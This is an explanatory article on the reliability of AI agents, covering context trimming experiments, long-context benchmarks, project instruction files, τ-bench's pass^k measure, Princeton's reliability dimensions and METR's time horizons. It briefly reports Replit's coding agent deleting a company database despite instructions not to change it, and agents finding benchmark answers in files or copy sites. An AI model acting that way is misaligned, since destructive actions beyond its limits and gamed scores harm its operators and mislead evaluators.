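Lewis ran the same open-weight model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, in two versions of one scaffold. The control version kept the whole conversation in the prompt and ended the run when it no longer fit in the context window, even if the patch was half finished. The trimming version started shortening old tool results once the prompt filled half the window. It kept the four newest results complete and cut the rest down to their beginning and end, keeping less of the older ones. In one run, it cut a result from 26,684 characters to 512. It also detected stalled work, such as a command that kept failing in the same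 way, and sent the model a message to try something else.

Each version attempted 169 tasks from SWE-bench Verified once, at each of three window sizes.

| Context window (tokens) | Solved with full history | Solved with trimming and stall messages |
|---|---|---|
| 20,480 | 43 | 72 |
| 43,008 | 76 | 87 |
| 262,144 | 102 | 101 |

With the smallest window, 34 tasks passed only in the trimming version and 5 only in the control, a split far too uneven to be chance. Three other open-weight models also did better with trimming at that size, although one of the gains (from 16 tasks to 25) could be chance. With the largest window, the advantage disappeared. The pattern was the same on SWE-bench Pro, where the control passed 31 of 316 tasks in a tight window and the trimming version passed 72, while in a wide window they passed 101 and 99.

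Much of the gain probably came from letting runs continue longer. With the smallest context window, the trimming version took twice as many steps as the control, which often stopped because it ran out of room. Ordinary products rarely stop for this reason. In *What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026), mini-SWE-agent, which doesn't manage its context, lost 11 of 45 attempts to a full window, while Claude Code and OpenCode, which compact the history, lost at most one.

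Lewis never tested trimming or the stall messages alone, so the experiment can't separate their effects. The trimming version also corrected a few predictable command mistakes. The stall messages could appear at any window size, yet agents with all the changes solved no more tasks than agents without them when the window was large. This suggests that trimming was the main cause, unless agents stall more often in a small window.

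### Why more text can hurt

Fewer than 1% of runs filled Lewis's largest window, so the result there is weak evidence about whether a very long history does harm. *LOCA-bench* (Zeng, Huang and He, 2026) tested this more directly with 15 kinds of office task. In one, the agent collects exam dates from a university's course website and emails and puts them in a spreadsheet. The request stays the same while the number of courses, announcements and emails grows.

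| Tasks completed, by amount of material (tokens) | 8,000 | 64,000 | 128,000 | 256,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 96.0% | 65.3% | 34.0% | 14.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 72.0% | 52.0% | 38.7% | 21.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 78.7% | 45.3% | 10.7% | 6.7% |

Some of this decline has causes other than length. A university with more courses also has more exams to record, and 256,000 tokens is more than Opus 4.5 can take in, so the scaffold cut off the oldest text. But the agents' behavior also changed beyond about 96,000 tokens. Most of them stopped increasing their number of tool calls even though there was more to read, and they more often forgot instructions or altered facts.

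One likely cause is that the relevant passage gets harder to find. *General Decision Models* (2026) sorted questions by where the supporting sentence appeared in texts of 4,000 to 16,000 tokens. DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GLM-5.3 did worst when that sentence was near the middle.

An agent's earlier errors also stay in its context. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025), models made more mistakes when their history already contained some, and hiding all but the latest turns let Gemma 3 12B continue for longer. This may matter less now, because *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) reports that reasoning before answering removed the effect in Qwen3 models. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026) describes another loop, in which agents in long conversations re-read files and repeat failed tool calls, adding more text to the context.

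Stale results can also mislead an agent. If it reads a time limit of 30 seconds in a settings file and later changes the limit to 60, both values are in its history. *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not* (2026) tested such conflicts in five small open models. Neutral filler left accuracy at 97% or higher in four of them, but a single statement with a conflicting value multiplied the loss of accuracy by 9 to 110.

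Length probably does some harm by itself, though. *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025) found that five models did 13.9% to 85% worse at mathematics, question answering and coding as the input grew, even when they could retrieve every relevant fact. Both results may be right, since looking up a value is easier than solving a problem with it.

Long tasks can also be harder for reasons unrelated to context. In *ProgramDistill* (2026), scores fell as tasks required more repairs that depended on one another, even among runs with prompts of similar length.

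### What newer models have improved

Newer models are much better at finding things in long texts. Chroma's *Context Rot* tested 18 models from the generation of GPT-4.1 and Claude 4 and found that they became less reliable as inputs grew longer, even on simple tasks. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a test where the model must pick out one of eight very similar items in a long conversation. With 512,000 to 1 million tokens, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 73.8% and GPT-6 Astra scored 96.3%. With half that much text, Astra scored 100%.

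Models still get mediocre scores on other tests, but input length isn't always the cause. On *GraphNIAH* (2026), which requires reasoning over networks of linked facts, GPT-5.6 Luna scored between 38% and 44% whether the input had 200,000 tokens or 922,000. Gemini 3.8 Flash's score fell from 71% to 60%, but the drop could be due to chance.

The gap remains wide when the text does not state the answer and the model has to work it out from many small changes. *LEAPS* (Yen, Mani and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could track balls under swapped cups, coins moved between piles, and orders in a market. With 512,000 tokens, leading models including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 were close to perfect on recall but often did no better than naive guessing on these three tasks. Yen and colleagues told the models not to use code, whereas an agent with a terminal could track the cups with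 a short program. The weakness therefore matters more for tasks that are hard to program, such as tracking which of a user's earlier instructions still apply. *LEAPS* did not test GPT-6 Astra.

### Remedies and what they lose

Retrieval keeps material outside the prompt. The scaffold searches it, either automatically or when the model issues a query, and adds only the best matches to the prompt. The model doesn't see anything the search misses, as Claude 2's low scores with keyword search on SWE-bench showed. A model is also unlikely to search for something without evidence that it exists.

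Summarising the history (compaction) lets the agent continue when its context window fills up. But OpenAI notes that each summary can leave out details, such as why a fix failed. Without that detail, the agent may try the same fix again.

An agent can also write notes to a file as it works and read them later. In an experimental Codex feature, GPT-6 Astra keeps notes from one context window to the next and can search earlier windows for details missing from the notes. This loses less information than repeated summarizing. The agent still has to notice that a detail is missing before it can search for it, and a note that was correct when written may be wrong after later edits.

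The last common remedy is to give parts of the job to sub-agents. Each starts with an empty context, reads what it needs and sends back a short report, so the main agent's context stays small. But the main agent never sees what a sub-agent left out. *Trained Agentic Context Management* (2026) trained a small model to split long documents among several agents. The model did worse than GPT-5.4 on short documents and matched it beyond 40,000 tokens, but errors in reading the parts and merging the reports compounded as documents grew. Delegation can also hurt performance on shorter jobs, as it did for Claude Sonnet 4.5 on EnterpriseOps-Gym.

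Any of these methods can remove something the agent needed. In *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, Mittal (2026) gave nine older models artificial tasks such as keeping account balances up to date. Each doubling of the number of steps cut the odds of success by about 36% when the models had the full history, and by half when the history was shortened. Hiding old turns had helped in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, but there the model needed only the latest state of the task. Trimming may help when the old text is clutter and hurt when the agent still depends on it, which would explain the opposite results.

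### Do written project instructions help?

Many software projects now include a file of instructions for coding agents, usually called AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md. It might describe how the code is organised, how to run the tests and which conventions to follow. Scaffolds load this file into the prompt at the start, and some can have the model write it.

*Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) tested these files with four agents, including Claude Code with Sonnet 4.5 and Codex with GPT-5.2. The tests used 300 SWE-bench tasks and 138 new tasks from 12 lesser-known projects whose developers had written such a file.

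| Change compared with no file | Tasks solved | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| File written by a model, SWE-bench | −0.5 points | +20% |
| File written by a model, new tasks | −2 points | +23% |
| File written by developers, new tasks | +2.4 points | +19% |

None of the changes in tasks solved is statistically significant. (The paper gives 19% as the largest cost increase from developers' files, but its own cost figures make that the average, with a rise of about 42% for GPT-5.2.)

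The agents did follow the instructions. They used a tool called uv 1.6 times per task when the file mentioned it and almost never otherwise. They also ran more tests and read more files, which explains the extra cost. But the overviews of the code didn't help them reach the relevant files sooner.

Khatri (2026), in *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?*, got a similar result from 288 runs on 17 tasks. Claude Code passed 53% of its runs without a context file and 56% with one, while Codex passed 59% without one and 57% with one. Because there were so few tasks, the study could easily have missed even a large effect. In the near misses that Khatri read, the agent had usually made a mistake in design or detail that no general project guide would have prevented. In one, the code was supposed to renew a login token before it expired, but the agent wrote code that retried after a failure.

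Files may still save time. *On the Impact of AGENTS.md Files* (2026) found that they cut average output by 20% and median completion time by 29%, the opposite of Gloaguen and colleagues' result. Some of the difference could come from what the files contain. An instruction to test everything adds work, but one of Khatri's projects had a file warning that the full test suite takes over 20 minutes. With that warning in its prompt, Claude Code ran the whole suite 2.4 times per attempt instead of 3.7 and finished about a quarter sooner, though this result comes from only a handful of tasks.

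### Contractors and maintainers

Developers who have worked on a project for years know a lot that isn't in any file. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) roughly measured how much this knowledge helps. They recorded how long maintainers of one of METR's internal code repositories took to resolve real issues, and hired skilled contractors to attempt the same work. Four issues have times for both groups.

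| Issue | Maintainer | Contractor | Ratio | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 min | 81 min | 16 | 76 min |
| 8 | 20 min | 113 min | 6 | 93 min |
| 9 (second part) | 5 min | 69 min | 14 | 64 min |
| 11 | 5 min | 93 min | 19 | 88 min |

The contractor's solution to issue 8 also needed changes before the maintainers could accept it, so a finished version would have taken longer.

Kwa and colleagues also ran three models from 2024 on the issues. Contractors' times predicted the models' success reasonably well, but maintainers' times didn't. Issue 11 needed only simple comments in ten files, yet no model fully succeeded in about 30 runs. Contractors often didn't know the project's tools, whereas the models were familiar with the tools but struggled with the wider codebase. That may be one reason instruction files help agents so little, since a list of tools mostly repeats what the model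 learned in training.

METR bases its time horizons mostly on people who are new to the task, like these contractors. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* therefore recommends interpreting a two-hour task as one that would take a new hire or freelancer two hours. An eight-hour time horizon does not mean an agent can do what an experienced employee does in eight hours.

The four issues allow a rough conversion. Suppose a job in an existing project would take a newcomer two hours. On average (using the geometric mean), the contractors took about 12 times as long as the maintainers, so dividing gives

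$$\frac{120\ \text{min}}{12} = 10\ \text{min}$$

for an experienced person, with a range of 6 to 21 minutes if the lowest and highest ratios are used instead. But perhaps newcomers pay a fixed cost to find their way around and then work at a similar speed. The contractors needed about 80 extra minutes on average, and subtracting gives

$$120\ \text{min} - 80\ \text{min} = 40\ \text{min}$$

For an eight-hour job, the two methods give much more distant estimates, 40 minutes and 6 hours 40 minutes. The data fit a fixed amount of extra time better, because the differences vary much less than the ratios. Still, three of the four issues took a maintainer only five minutes, so they are weak evidence about a day's work. A newcomer on a long job would probably keep running into unfamiliar parts of the project, which would put the answer between the two estimates.

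This conversion applies to work inside an established project. METR designed its time-horizon tasks to need little background, so experience would save less time on them.

### Learning on the job

The maintainers learned what they know by working on the project, but a model can't learn that way because its weights stay fixed. Some people therefore argue that agents will be less useful than their test scores suggest. New employees often produce little at first, and Kwa and colleagues estimate that they start to create value after about a month. Employers accept this because employees remember what they have learned. An agent's hundredth task on a project will go no better than its first unless something in its prompt has changed, and much of what a colleague picks up, such as which test fails for no good reason, is too minor for anyone to write down.

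The reply is that a long context and saved notes can substitute for learning. An agent reads far faster than a person, so it could read a project's past discussions and its own notes at the start of each task and avoid losing most of the 80 minutes that the contractor lost. Better recall over a million tokens makes this more plausible. *Harness Evolution Hits a Ceiling* (2026) also provides some evidence that notes from experience help. Removing a file of accumulated lessons lowered two small models' scores on unseen tasks by 0.076 and 0.120. Kwa and colleagues suggest that an AI with a one-month time horizon could acquire context as a new employee does.

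The weak point in this reply is that the model has to learn from the text as well as find things in it. *LEAPS* includes tasks that resemble getting to know a colleague, such as predicting a chess player's next move from past games, or ranking papers as a particular reviewer would. More examples should make these easier. Instead, performance tended to decline in very long contexts, sometimes after an initial improvement, and many models barely beat naive guesses. (Some of the worst results came from forecasting markets, where nobody should expect much.)

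The tests of AGENTS.md files don't show whether an agent does better when it keeps its own notes, because other people or a setup command wrote those files before the work began. A better test would be to give an agent a hundred tasks from one project in order, let it keep its own notes, and compare its later results with those of an identical agent whose notes are erased after each task.

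## Customer-service agents that must succeed every time

A coding agent whose patch fails the tests can usually try again. An agent that handles a refund normally gets one chance with each customer, and the company receives the same kind of request thousands of times. Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*, built a benchmark for this situation and proposed pass^k as a way to measure consistency on it. (τ is the Greek letter tau. Princeton's leaderboard lists the airline part as TAU-bench Airline.)

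### A simulated customer, a policy and a database

The benchmark covers an online shop and an airline. The shop's database holds 500 customers, 50 products and 1,000 orders, and the agent has 15 tools, most of them for looking things up or changing records. The agent's prompt contains the company's policy, which, for example, lets a customer exchange items from a delivered order only once. Another language model plays the customer, following an instruction that the agent can't see.

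One such customer, Mei Davis, wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. If the shop can do only the return or the exchange, she wants whichever saves her more money, but she wants to know both amounts. The agent passes if it records the return of the bottle, makes no other change to the database, and includes the figures 54.04 and 41.64 in its messages, however the rest of the conversation goes.

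This makes grading quick and objective, but the grader misses some violations. An agent that returned the bottle without asking the customer to confirm would break the policy and still pass. The method also works only if each request has exactly one correct outcome. Yao and colleagues looked for ambiguous requests by running GPT-4 Turbo more than 40 times on every shop task and examining the tasks it rarely or never solved.

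### The results in 2024

The best model at the time, GPT-4o, solved 61.2% of the shop tasks and 35.2% of the airline tasks in a single attempt. Its chance of solving the same shop task in all eight attempts was below 25%.

Yao and colleagues reviewed 36 of GPT-4o's failures in the shop. In 55% of them, the agent chose a wrong detail, such as the wrong lamp from a long list, or gave the customer wrong or incomplete information. In 25%, it took the wrong kind of action. For example, when one customer wanted to exchange two items, the agent exchanged one straight away, which used up the only exchange the policy allowed. In 19%, the agent left part of the request undone.

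Without the policy in its prompt, GPT-4o scored only 4.4 points lower on the shop tasks, so most of its successes there probably came from common sense rather than reading the rules. On the airline tasks, where the baggage allowance depends on cabin class and membership level, its score fell by 22.4 points.

### Two ways to count repeated attempts

Suppose a tester runs each task $n$ times and $c$ of those attempts succeed. Yao and colleagues estimate the two measures as

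$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \mathbb{E}_{\text{task}}\left[\binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}\right] \qquad \text{pass}^{\wedge}k = \mathbb{E}_{\text{task}}\left[\binom{c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}\right]$$

where $\mathbb{E}_{\text{task}}$ is the average over tasks and $\binom{n}{k}$ is the number of ways to pick $k$ attempts out of $n$. If an agent succeeds in 6 of 10 attempts at a task, there are 45 possible pairs of attempts. Both attempts succeed in 15 pairs and both fail in 6, so pass^2 is 15/45, or 33%, and pass@2 is 39/45, or 87%. (Squaring 60% would give 36%, but squaring a rate measured on few attempts gives too high an answer on average.)

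Two agents with the same pass@1 can differ enormously on these measures:

| | pass@1 | pass@8 | pass^8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady agent: always solves the same 60% of tasks | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Erratic agent: has a 60% chance on every task | 60% | 99.9% | 1.7% |

The erratic agent's figures are $1 - 0.4^8$ and $0.6^8$. Real agents fall in between. If GPT-4o had been purely erratic, its pass^8 in the shop would have been about 2%, so it must have been dependable on many of the tasks. Some of its variation also came from the simulated customer, whose wording Yao and colleagues let vary from one trial to the next.

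METR found a similar mixture in software work. Among tasks near GPT-5's 50% time horizon, the model always solved about a third, never solved another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If it solved each mixed task half the time, its pass@1 would be 50% and its pass^8 about 33%, with nearly all of the pass^8 score coming from the tasks it always solves.

The right measure depends on what happens after a failure. Pass@k suits programming, where tests can pick out an attempt that works. A shop can't issue refunds in several ways and keep only the best result, because each attempt affects a customer.

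### Where newer models stand

Scores on the airline tasks have risen a lot. Princeton University's *TAU-bench Airline* page lists Claude Opus 4 at 44%, and the university's *Provider* page for Google lists Gemini 3.0 Pro at 58.8% on the same 50 tasks. Flaws in the benchmark caused part of the remaining gap. Cuadron and colleagues found errors in 24 of the 50 tasks, including wrong answer keys and unclear instructions. On the 26 tasks without known errors, Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 80.8% and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 82.1%.

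That page lists Gemini 2.5 Pro at 52.8% on all 50 tasks and 71.8% on the clean ones, so a fifth of all its attempts were counted as failures largely because of bad tasks. GPT-4o's 35.2% from 2024 has the same problem and can't be compared directly with the newer scores.

Researchers still use the benchmark and its measure of consistency. *CAST* (2026), a paper on training agents to use tools more reliably, evaluates them with pass^k on τ-bench and τ-trait. τ-trait is an extension of τ-bench with 218 tasks, in which the simulated customers have different personalities and some contact a telecom or telehealth company.

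### How small errors add up

An agent may need dozens of correct steps to finish one task. If it gets each step right with probability $p$, errors are independent, and a single error ruins the task, it completes $n$ steps with probability

$$P(\text{success}) = p^n$$

At 99% per step, the agent gets through 100 steps 37% of the time. At 99.9%, it does so 90% of the time. The number of steps it can complete with a 50% chance is $\ln 0.5 / \ln p$, which gives 69 steps at 99% and 693 at 99.9%. An improvement of less than one percentage point, which a benchmark of short tasks would barely register, makes the manageable task ten times longer. (The half-life model of METR's time horizons starts from a similar assumption of a constant error rate.)

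Fortune (2025) reported a well-known version of this argument from Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. He said that with a 1% error rate over 5,000 steps, the chance of a correct answer becomes "random". Taken literally, the formula gives far worse odds, because $0.99^{5000}$ is less than one in a billion billion. If the formula were right, agents would almost never finish very long tasks.

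The estimate is too pessimistic mainly because agents can recover from errors, as they often did after failed tool calls on CORE-Bench. If an agent notices and repairs nine out of ten of its errors, a 1% error rate is effectively 0.1%, and the success rate over 100 steps rises from 37% to 90%. But some errors can't be repaired. Once GPT-4o had exchanged the first item, it had no way to get the customer a second exchange.

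Errors aren't independent either. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha and colleagues gave models the plan and the facts they needed, so that failures came from carrying out the steps. Larger models got through many more turns, even when the smaller ones were almost perfect on a single turn. Accuracy per step also fell as runs got longer, partly because, as noted earlier, mistakes in the history tend to lead to more. Making the models bigger didn't fix this, but reasoning before answering did let them carry out much longer tasks in a single turn. So the formula can also be too optimistic if someone measures $p$ on short runs and applies it to long ones.

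Estimates for chains of AI tools often use the same multiplication. *AI agents are getting more capable, but reliability is lagging* (Kahn, 2026) describes three medical tools with accuracies of 90%, 85% and 97% and a combined reliability of 74%. That figure is the product of the three accuracies, which assumes that any error by any tool spoils the diagnosis, though a wrong word in a transcript, for example, would often be harmless.

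### Princeton's four dimensions of reliability

Pass^k measures only whether an agent succeeds repeatedly. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) gives a fuller account of reliability, drawing on aviation, nuclear power and other fields where failures are dangerous. It divides reliability into four dimensions, with twelve measures in all.

Consistency is how similar repeated runs of the same task are in their outcome, the steps the agent takes and their order, and their cost. An agent may complete the order every time but charge the credit card before checking the stock on some runs and after checking it on others. An interruption halfway through would then have different consequences from run to run.

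The researchers measured robustness by comparing accuracy before and after a disturbance. They made tools fail at random, renamed fields and changed date formats, and had another model rephrase the instructions.

Predictability is how well the agent's confidence indicates whether its answer is right. After each task, the agent rated from 0 to 100 how likely its answer was to be right. Calibration is high if, for example, answers given with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. Discrimination is high if correct answers get higher confidence than wrong ones.

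Safety is defined narrowly as how often the agent breaks a rule and how much harm follows. The overall score is the plain average of the other three measures. It excludes safety because an average would hide a rare catastrophe.

The preprint covered 14 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released over about 18 months, with five runs per task on GAIA and the 26 clean airline tasks. Accuracy rose steadily, while reliability improved only a little. Agents handled crashed tools well but often did worse after a harmless change of wording. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models have more ways to solve a task.

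Kahn reports that reliability rose half as fast as accuracy on the general benchmark and one-seventh as fast on the customer-service benchmark. Kahn probably has the two benchmarks reversed, since Rabanser and colleagues report moderate reliability gains on τ-bench, the customer-service benchmark, and hardly any on GAIA, the general one.

The team has since corrected a mistake in the preprint. Its measure of outcome consistency gave a task zero unless every run ended the same way, so an agent that succeeded four times out of five scored no better than one with an even split. The corrected measure for a task with success rate $\hat{p}$ is

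$$(2\hat{p} - 1)^2$$

which gives 0.36 for four successes out of five and 0 for an even split. An agent that always fails scores 1, the same as one that always succeeds, because the measure is meant to be separate from ability.

The final version covers 15 models over 24 months, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, the latest from May 2026. Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* reports the same pattern as before. Accuracy jumped with the new models, but reliability rose only slightly on τ-bench, and GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors on GAIA. The team also fixed its GAIA scaffold. Agents had been able to find the answers in a file or on websites that copy the benchmark, and a missing import had made every task with an Excel file fail.

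The corrected measure also gives a rough estimate of pass^2, the chance of solving a task twice in a row. Since $(2p-1)^2 = 1 - 4p(1-p)$, the measure shows how often one of two attempts succeeds and the other fails. On the clean airline tasks, Gemini 2.5 Flash's accuracy of 59% and outcome consistency of 0.73 imply a pass^2 of about 50%. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, 82% and 0.79 imply about 75%.

### Does reliability really lag behind accuracy?

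Comparing the two trends in points is questionable because the scales are so different. The agents on Princeton's tracker range from 17% to 80% in accuracy but only from 0.69 to 0.87 in reliability. Reliability has less room to rise because even the lowest score is already high. The two measures are also only loosely related. On Princeton University's *Benchmark* page for GAIA, an agent with 26% accuracy has a reliability of 0.82, and one with 79% accuracy has a reliability of 0.84.

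A fairer test is what share of the remaining shortfall each generation removed. If accuracy rises from 59% to 81%, failures fall from 41% to 19%, a drop of just over half. The same calculation works for reliability, where the shortfall is the distance between the score and 1. The figures below compare Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash with 3.5 Flash, and Gemini 2.5 Pro with 3.1 Pro.

| | Gain in accuracy | Gain in reliability | Cut in failures | Cut in unreliability |
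|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flash, τ-bench | 22 points | 14 points | 53% | 50% |
| Flash, GAIA | 33 points | 10 points | 61% | 38% |
| Pro, τ-bench | 10 points | 5 points | 37% | 26% |
| Pro, GAIA | 24 points | 4 points | 50% | 18% |

Measured this way, the lag nearly disappears for the Flash models on τ-bench, shrinks for the Pro models there, and remains large on GAIA's open-ended tasks. The size of the lag therefore depends heavily on the scale used to measure it.

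The near-tie on τ-bench needs a closer look, because part of the reliability score there is accuracy under another name. The predictability component is a Brier score,

$$1 - \frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T}(c_i - y_i)^2$$

where $T$ is the number of answers, $c_i$ is the agent's confidence in answer $i$, and $y_i$ is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if not. An agent that always reports 100% confidence gets a score equal to its accuracy. The Gemini models come close to this: 2.5 Flash has an accuracy of 59% and a predictability of 0.60, and 3.5 Flash has 81% and 0.82. That rise accounts for about half of the gain in overall reliability. Meanwhile discrimination stayed at 0.52 to 0.53, where 0.5 is pure chance, so 3.5 Flash was no better than its predecessor at telling its right answers from its wrong ones.

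Consistency results are also mixed. On τ-bench, the Flash models' outcome consistency rose from 0.73 to 0.86, but their overall consistency score rose only from 0.75 to 0.78 because the newer model varied more in the steps it took. That variation might matter to an auditor but wouldn't affect most customers.

In their blog post *New Paper*, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan point out that a straight line through their results would reach perfect reliability in about three years. They don't believe this projection, because they expect going from 99% to 99.9% to be as hard as going from 90% to 99%. They also concede that their choice of measures was partly subjective, although they fixed the list before running the experiments.

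Their study used one scaffold per benchmark, and they expect that other scaffolds, such as Claude Code or Codex, could produce quite different reliability profiles. They also turned off random variation in the models' output where they could, which may make agents look more consistent than they are in practice.

### When an unreliable agent is good enough

Rabanser and colleagues distinguish tools that help a person from agents that act alone. A programmer who reads every suggestion can put up with bad ones, but when nobody checks an agent's work, its failures reach the customer. In one case they describe, Air Canada's chatbot told a grieving customer that he could claim a discount after his trip. The airline refused to pay, and a tribunal ordered it to compensate him.

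A simple calculation shows where the line falls. Let $p$ be the agent's success rate, $V$ the value of a success, $c$ the cost of checking one result, and $L$ the loss from a failure that nobody notices. Suppose that a check catches every failure and that failed work is worth nothing. Then the average gain per task is

$$\text{unchecked: } pV - (1-p)L \qquad\qquad \text{checked: } pV - c$$

If an agent succeeds with probability $p$, a success is worth $V$, an uncaught failure loses $L$, and a check that catches every failure costs $c$, then delegating without a check is better than not delegating when $p > L/(V+L)$. Delegating with a check is better than not delegating when $p > c/V$. Checking is better than not checking when $(1-p)L > c$.

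Suppose a success is worth $20 and a check costs $4. The table compares an agent that succeeds on 82% of tasks, roughly Gemini 3.1 Pro's score on the clean airline tasks, with a hypothetical agent that succeeds on 99%.

| Success rate | Cost of an unnoticed failure | Gain per task, unchecked | Gain per task, checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 82% | $5 | $15.50 | $12.40 |
| 82% | $200 | −$19.60 | $12.40 |
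| 99% | $200 | $17.80 | $15.80 |

If a failure costs little, as with a poor product suggestion, an agent that fails 18% of the time needs no supervision. If each failure costs $200, the same agent loses money unchecked but is still useful with a check. It would have to succeed more than 91% of the time to be worth using unchecked, and more than 98% of the time to be more profitable without the check than with it.

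Consistency matters, even though these formulas contain only the average success rate, because it changes what a company can do about failures. Suppose the steady and erratic agents from before both succeed on 60% of requests, and each failure costs $200. Once the company knows which requests the steady agent can handle, it can send the others to its staff. It then earns $12 per incoming request ($0.6 \times 20$) with no checking and no losses. With the erratic agent, it has to check everything and earns $8 per request.

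The result reverses if the company can discard a failed attempt and run the erratic agent again, paying only for another check. It then needs $1/0.6$ attempts on average and earns $20 - 4/0.6$, or about $13.33. An erratic agent can therefore be worth more than a steady one for drafting code or text, where a failed attempt does no harm. Retries don't help in the same way once an agent has sent a refund, because the company can't simply discard that attempt.

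A company could also check fewer results if the agent's confidence showed which ones to check. For most of the models on τ-bench, keeping only the most confident answers was no better than keeping a random selection. Only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 did better, and only modestly. Confidence was more useful on GAIA.

Rabanser and colleagues think agents that act alone where the stakes are high would need 99.9% to 99.999% accuracy before unpredictable failures stopped mattering. In the example where a success is worth $20, an agent with 99.9% accuracy breaks even if an unnoticed failure costs about $20,000, and one with 99.999% accuracy breaks even if it costs about $2 million. Few mistaken refunds could cost that much, but a mistake by an agent with write access to a company's main database might. In July 2025, Replit's coding agent deleted such a database despite instructions not to change it.

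## How METR's time horizon depends on its tasks, its threshold and its curve

METR's time horizon depends on how an agent's success rate falls as jobs get longer, unlike a success rate on refund requests, which covers jobs of roughly one size. METR introduced the measure in March 2025 in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, an earlier version of the paper by Kwa and colleagues. Forecasters have since used METR's graph of rising horizons to predict when AI will be able to do months of work. The horizon is based on how long tasks take humans, and agents that succeed at a two-hour task usually finish it several times faster.

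### From timed people to a curve

From January to November 2026, METR's main suite was Time Horizon 1.1 (TH1.1), with 228 tasks that take people between a second and about 30 hours. Of these, 66 are very short, 157 are mostly longer software tasks, and five are machine learning research problems.

METR pays skilled professionals, called baseliners, to attempt the tasks, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. If one person needs one hour and another needs four, the task counts as two hours ($\sqrt{1 \times 4}$), not the ordinary average of two and a half. A typical task has about four attempts. METR had no usable times for 29% of the tasks and relied on an expert's estimate for each (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026, *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*).

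The agent then attempts each task, usually six to eight times, and every attempt either passes or fails. After checking suspicious passes for cheating, METR fits a logistic curve to the results. In *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results*, METR (2026) gives a formula equivalent to

$$p(t) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

Here $p(t)$ is the predicted chance of success on a task that takes people time $t$, $h$ is the 50% horizon, and $\beta$ sets how steeply success falls with length. The fit gives less weight to each task from a large family of similar ones. Solving for $t$ gives the horizon at any success rate $p$:

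$$t_p = h\left(\frac{1}{p} - 1\right)^{1/\beta}$$

For GPT-5, METR's original report gave a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes and an 80% horizon of 25 minutes, figures collected by tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*. At 80%, the bracket is 1/4, so

$$\beta = \frac{\ln 4}{\ln(137/25)} \approx 0.81$$

With this slope, the curve predicts that GPT-5 succeeds on 86% of 15-minute tasks and 26% of eight-hour tasks.

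Both horizons have to come from the same release, because METR revises its estimates. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that by April 2026 METR put GPT-5's 50% horizon at about 3 hours. Pairing that with the old 25-minute horizon would produce a slope that fits neither set of results.

### The half-life model

Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, proposed a simpler curve in 2025. Suppose an agent has the same chance of a fatal error in every minute of task time, measured by how long a person would take. Split a task of length $t$ into $n$ short pieces, each with a failure chance of $\lambda t/n$. The agent gets through all of them with probability $(1 - \lambda t/n)^n$, which approaches $e^{-\lambda t}$ as the pieces shrink. This is the $p^n$ formula for chains of steps, with minutes in place of steps. Like radioactive decay, it has a half-life $h$:

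$$S(t) = e^{-\lambda t} = 2^{-t/h}$$

Setting $S$ to 0.8 gives the 80% horizon:

$$t_{80} = h \log_2(1/0.8) \approx 0.32\,h$$

The model therefore predicts the 80% horizon from the 50% horizon alone. METR's estimates show a much wider gap between them.

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon predicted by half-life | 80% horizon estimated by METR | Estimated ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 92 min | 30 min | 20 min | 0.22 |
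| GPT-5 | 137 min | 44 min | 25 min | 0.18 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 719 min | 231 min | about 70 min | 0.10 |

The first two rows come from the original suite and the third from TH1.1. (The 70 minutes for Opus 4.6 is a back-calculation from an adjusted value of 1 hour 16 minutes, which METR describes as 9% higher than the unadjusted one.)

A mix of easy and hard tasks would widen the gap even if every task followed Ord's model exactly. Suppose an agent has a half-life of 30 minutes on half of the tasks and 8 hours on the other half. Its average success is

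$$S(t) = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(2^{-t/0.5} + 2^{-t/8}\right)$$

with $t$ in hours. This falls to 80% at 20 minutes and to 50% at 91 minutes, almost exactly the pair for o3. The hard tasks pull the average below 80% early on, while the easy ones keep it above 50% for much longer. The match with o3 is partly a product of the numbers chosen, but there is independent evidence of a mix. Nguyen and Fithian calculate that if task length alone determined an agent's chances, about 60% of its sets of repeated attempts would be all passes or all failures. The actual share was 83%.

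Some of the gap comes from the fitting method. A logistic curve predicts near-certain success on very short tasks, so when an agent occasionally fails one, the whole fitted curve becomes flatter. METR measured this effect by editing Opus 4.6's results so that it passed every attempt at tasks under 15 minutes. Its 80% horizon almost doubled, to over 2 hours, but its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the edits only improved its results.

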